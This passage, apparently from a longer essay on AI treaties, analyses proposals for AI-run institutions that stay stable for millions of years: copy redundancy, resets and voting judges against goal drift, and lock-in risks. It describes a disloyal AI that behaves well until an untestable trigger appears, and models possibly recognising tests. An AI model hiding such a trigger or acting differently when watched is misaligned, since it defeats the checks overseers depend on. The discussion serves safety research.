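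A compute threshold loses its effect as training becomes more efficient. A stored AI mind that understood why the threshold existed would be an improvement, because it could apply the same purpose to training methods that nobody had thought of in 2026. But states also need a rule that each of them can check for itself, and they could rely on the mind's rulings only if they trusted it.

The record also has to survive physically. Suppose a computer stores a yes-or-no item, and each copy has a 1 per cent chance of flipping in any year (real hardware is far more reliable). The institution keeps three copies, compares them once a year, and resets any copy that disagrees with the other two. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies flip in the same year, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 per cent. Adding more copies reduces the risk very quickly.

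| Number of copies | Chance that the majority goes wrong in a year | Chance that it goes wrong within a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | practically certain |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | practically certain |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million | 29% |
| 11 | 1 in 2.3 billion | 0.04% |

Each extra pair of copies cuts the yearly risk almost thirtyfold. A mind would contain an enormous number of such items, but extra copies could make up for this. Keeping 33 copies of each item would protect a quadrillion items better than 11 copies protect one. Error-correcting codes are also much more efficient than plain copying.

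The risk never reaches zero, however. With 11 copies, the chance of an error is about 36 per cent over a billion years and 99 per cent over ten billion. To keep the risk low for ever, the institution would have to keep adding copies, but the universe will eventually run out of usable resources. This objection is correct but hardly matters for anyone designing an AI treaty.

A more practical problem is that the calculation assumes the copies fail independently. Suppose there is also a one-in-a-million chance each year that a single event, such as a war or a shared software fault, corrupts every copy. The chance of lasting a million years is then at most 37 per cent, however many copies there are. Finnveden and colleagues propose spreading the copies around the world, so that no earthquake or meteor could destroy them all. They also note that large asteroids and volcanic eruptions mainly threaten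 people by blocking out the sun, and that an AI civilisation could get its energy from other sources. Deliberate attacks remain a threat, and their main uncertainty about hostile actors is cybersecurity, because a hack might do worldwide damage where power is centralised.

### AI staff that keep their goals

AI systems do not age, and a copy can replace any system that an accident destroys. But preserving an AI's original program is not enough to preserve its goals. The AI has to learn about the world to do its job, and what it learns can change its goals even if the program runs without error. Human values seem to be mixed up with habits and intuitions that change with experience, and the same may be true of AI. The concepts the founders used to express a goal may also shift. For example, a ban on "training" dangerous models would become hard to interpret if AI came to learn in an entirely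 different way.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest several protections. The institution could frequently reset its AI systems to a state it had already tested. For an important new decision, it could start fresh copies with the original values, brief them in different ways and let them argue. An AI doing long research could have supervisors that spent much less time on the subject, so that whatever changed the researcher's goals would be less likely to change theirs. A very cautious institution could even ban lines of thought that might change its values, though this would end progress in philosophy.

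An AI-run institution could also have several AI judges vote. If 11 judges each had an independent 10 per cent chance of having drifted, the chance that most of them had would be only about 0.03 per cent. But copies of one model share the same training, so they may share the same flaw. A 1 per cent chance of a flaw affecting all 11 would make the vote fail at least 1 per cent of the time. Finnveden and colleagues therefore claim only that voting removes drift that is effectively random, and they suggest giving the judges slightly different backgrounds.

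Testing could also miss a disloyal AI that behaves well until it sees something testers can't produce in advance, such as the factors of a very large number. Finnveden and colleagues would supervise the AI whenever such an input appeared and use tools that examine its internal computations. They expect AI to help improve these tools, which would have to be much better than today's.

Upgrading the AI staff would bring back a form of succession. If each new generation had a 99.9 per cent chance of inheriting the right goals, those goals would have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand upgrades. The institution could avoid this by never upgrading, but it would then have to stop everyone else from building something better. An AI treaty already faces the same problem of holding back technology, and the institution would face it for as long as better AI remained possible.

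### How AI might prevent the usual causes of collapse

Finnveden and colleagues give four reasons why governments have failed to last and argue that none of them would have to apply to an institution run by AI.

| Cause | Example | How an AI-run institution might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Nazi Germany's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after 12 years | It covers the whole world, so no foreign power remains |
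| Succession | Egyptians gradually went back to their old gods after the pharaoh Akhenaten died | Its staff do not age or die |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | It is too far ahead for any invention to let a weaker group overtake it |
| Rebellion | Soldiers launch a coup, or allow one | Loyal AI does the work of soldiers and officials |

How much ageless staff would help is uncertain. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite Anders Sandberg's finding that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. This suggests that most dictators lose power for reasons other than aging, so an institution would gain more from loyal soldiers than from immortal leaders.

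Everything in the right-hand column depends on Finnveden and colleagues' assumption that the institution has uncontested military and economic superiority and can make as many loyal AI systems as it needs. In principle it could assign one to watch each person on Earth, although they consider this far more than stability would require. They think it might be enough to control very destructive weapons and stop people from leaving for parts of space that the institution did not govern. In 2022, eight AI chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's output. The price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade. At the fastest rate, the annual cost would fall to about $2 trillion in ten years, and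 at the slowest, to about $3 trillion in thirty.

An AI treaty organisation would have far less power than this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, for example, would leave both the United States and China with their armed forces. An AI inspectorate under such a treaty might keep its mandate unchanged for a million years and still be denied access to the sites it wanted to inspect, as the International Atomic Energy Agency has been in Iran.

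### How confident Finnveden and colleagues are

Finnveden and colleagues call their arguments about storing information and resisting disruption solid. They are less sure that AI would keep pursuing the intended goals, because they cannot identify and rule out every source of drift. They are especially confident that a society could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, since it could do so by giving up economic growth and new technology. Leaving aside encounters with alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and they say their arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20 per cent. These estimates concern whether such stability is possible, so the chance that anyone will achieve it must be lower.

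They point out that an institution does not have to be extremely stable at the start. Its founders could secure a few decades of stability, then use that time to develop technology that would keep it stable for a few centuries, and so on. If an institution's yearly risk of failure started at 1 per cent and halved every 20 years, it would have about a 67 per cent chance of never failing, compared with 13 per cent if the risk halved only once a century. Early improvements therefore matter much more than late ones, and the institution is most likely to fail while people still run most of it.

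The founders would not have to choose permanent goals at the start either. They could first make society stable in other ways and spend centuries reflecting on the rest. This flexibility would make it easier to get governments to join. It would also make lock-in harder to oppose, because there might never be a particular day when anyone decided to make the goals permanent.

### Why it cannot rescue a treaty signed before AGI

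Finnveden and colleagues assume that people will have solved alignment. They reasonably point out that the institution needs to solve only an easier version of the problem. Its AI would not have to be superhuman, and the AI's values would only have to be close to the founders'. With no competitors, the institution could use slow and expensive methods of checking the AI. They think this version is probably solvable with enough time and investment.

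Current evidence falls far short of that. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It also acknowledges that it could be wrong, for example because models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, or because some misalignment may appear only in particular contexts. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

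METR based its fairly lightweight review only on Anthropic's internal report, so the review is better evidence of gaps in the case for safety than of danger in the models. But METR's main reason for reassurance could not apply to an AI-run institution, whose staff would have to be capable enough to defend it against everyone else. A mistake would also be harder to repair than the collapse of a treaty. If people fail to solve alignment in time, Finnveden and colleagues think misaligned AI systems would probably rule the world.

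The third claim also assumes an agreement among most of the world's powers, which has been hard to get. Fearon's bargaining model implies that states would hold out especially long over a deal this permanent. Finnveden and colleagues accept that coordination is a bigger obstacle than cost. They suggest that AI might help. Rival states could jointly design AI systems to pursue a compromise and give those systems the military power to enforce it, so neither side would have to trust the other's future governments.

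Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives a good reason to doubt that rivals could build such "treaty bots" together. The Underhanded C Contest challenges programmers to write code that looks innocent to expert judges but does something malicious. The 2015 task was to write software for nuclear inspectors that would compare a country's warheads with a trusted reference and answer only yes or no. The winning program accepted an object with very little nuclear material as a genuine warhead, so a country could have claimed credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Assadi reports that a formally verifiable programming language might have prevented this trick. However, nobody can yet read the goals of a large neural network nearly as well as an expert can read a short program.

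Even if all these problems can be solved, the solutions will come too late for an institution that states build before transformative AI. It has to rely on human staff and governments, with the failure rates these have had since 1815. A treaty that forbids AGI cannot use AGI to enforce the ban, so it could at most be transitional. But Finnveden and colleagues say that AI well below human level in some areas might be enough for extreme stability. A treaty could allow inspectors to use such systems, but this would not give the inspectors power over the states that employed them.

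The earlier stages therefore limit the chance of reaching the durable one. Suppose a treaty has a 60 per cent chance of lasting until researchers can build trustworthy AGI, its members then have a 30 per cent chance of agreeing to hand over power, and the handover has an 80 per cent chance of going as intended. The overall chance is about 14 per cent, even if the AI-run institution can never fail afterwards. The figures are invented, but the handover looks like the weakest stage. Whoever influenced the institution's design would influence everything that followed, so states would have more reason than ever to cheat or refuse.

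### When permanence is the danger

An institution that could do all this would be a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a self-enforcing moral code that everyone had adopted. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form one.

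A singleton can solve global coordination problems, including arms races, but "all the eggs are in one basket", as Bostrom puts it. This is the same worry as the "single point of failure" in the 2018 paper. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it, which would help as long as the singleton stayed good.

In a post for Econlib, Caplan (2005) argues that totalitarian regimes last only if they manage succession well. While free countries exist, a regime must let its future leaders learn from those countries or fall dangerously behind. But what the leaders see abroad can destroy their faith in the system. Caplan therefore fears technology that solves the succession problem, and any movement towards world government. Finnveden and colleagues rely on both to make an institution last, so their methods would preserve a tyranny for a million years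 about as well as a wise agreement.

A global regime could also survive stagnation. Caplan, in a passage that Assadi quotes, observes that "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than avoiding only the changes that threaten the regime. Finnveden and colleagues similarly find stability easiest to defend when a society gives up growth and new technology.

In 2008 Caplan guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance of a world totalitarian government emerging within the next thousand years and lasting for at least a thousand (reproduced in Econlib 2008). It is hard to see how anyone could do better than a guess. He adds that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the justification for the world government that makes such a regime possible. This is partly an objection to creating any global governance, but it is most serious for permanent institutions, because people can outlive a temporary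 tyranny.

Well-meaning founders could also do lasting harm by making mistaken values permanent. In 1815, when states founded the Rhine Commission, slavery was legal in much of the Americas and hardly any women could vote. If governments then could have made their values permanent, many would have thought they were protecting civilisation. People today probably hold some views that their descendants will find just as wrong, but cannot tell which ones.

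### Stable institutions that can still change their minds

Refusing to lock anything in does not remove this danger, because someone else may do it. If there were a 0.1 per cent chance each year that some group permanently fixed its own values, the chance of this happening within a thousand years would be 63 per cent. Finnveden and colleagues argue that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from becoming permanent. They cite Toby Ord's suggestion that if people lock in anything, it should be a commitment to minimise lock-in.

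They also think an institution could resist every source of change except those its founders endorsed, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Constitutions already do something like this on a smaller scale. Germany's constitution lets voters replace the government and change most laws, but it doesn't let any majority abolish democracy by amendment. An AI-run institution could in theory prevent coups and still accept election results.

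This is much more attractive than permanent rule by one set of values, but it is also less stable. Finnveden and colleagues describe an institution that wants to stay in power, obey the population and avoid interfering with people's beliefs. If a new technology led people to want a different institution, the existing one would have to give up one of these aims. A permanent ban on dangerous AI would face the same choice if voters came to believe the danger had passed. If they were right, the institution should let them end the ban. If they were wrong, obeying them could be fatal, and overruling them would turn the institution into the kind of regime Caplan fears.

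A narrow mandate reduces the problem but does not remove it. A mistaken ban on one technology would do less harm than a mistaken view of how everyone should live, but the institution would still need enough power to enforce the ban on everyone. An agreement made under today's uncertainty should probably have rules that the public can see being changed and that are hard to break secretly. Such rules could last only while enough people supported them.

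### What competition would decide instead

Assadi argues that without some kind of restraint, competition may determine how the world develops, and that it could develop in a direction almost nobody wanted. If so, having no permanent institutions may not be the safer option, because each generation may not get to choose for itself.

The main historical example is farming. Early farmers had more malnutrition and disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two fought over territory. After thousands of years nearly everyone was a farmer, though nobody had chosen this for humanity. Something similar could happen among digital minds that can copy and modify themselves. Competition would favour the most productive, and Assadi mentions Bostrom's extreme case, in which they lose conscious experience because it does not help them compete.

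Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent this: a world government, strong coordination among many actors, or a technological advantage for defence so great that groups could safely ignore their rivals. If competition is certain to decide the future when all three are absent, the chance that it will do so is at least the chance of all three being absent. Someone who thinks each condition has a 50 per cent chance of being absent, given that the earlier ones are absent, should put the overall chance at 12.5 per cent or more. To get below 1 per cent, they would have to be about 79 per cent confident that each condition will be met, again given that the earlier ones are absent.

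Competition may not otherwise decide which institutions survive. Many modern countries keep policies that seem to make them less competitive, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, and rivals have not conquered them as a result. Assadi replies that this freedom may be temporary, because rich societies can afford such choices but economic growth may eventually stop while populations keep rising. Rapid technological change also keeps altering which practices win, and if it slowed, competition would have more time to eliminate the less competitive ones. This warning is plausible for the very long run but has little bearing on the next century.

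Assadi's argument supports some form of lasting restraint, but only weakly supports an AI-run world government. Even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny fraction of the time the Earth can support life, and competition could resume when it ended. Assadi also warns that moving towards world government increases the risk of global tyranny, and suggests that promoting coordination among many states may be more promising. Such coordination avoids relying on a single government, but it requires states to keep renewing their agreements. So far, they have sustained security agreements for decades, but not for centuries.
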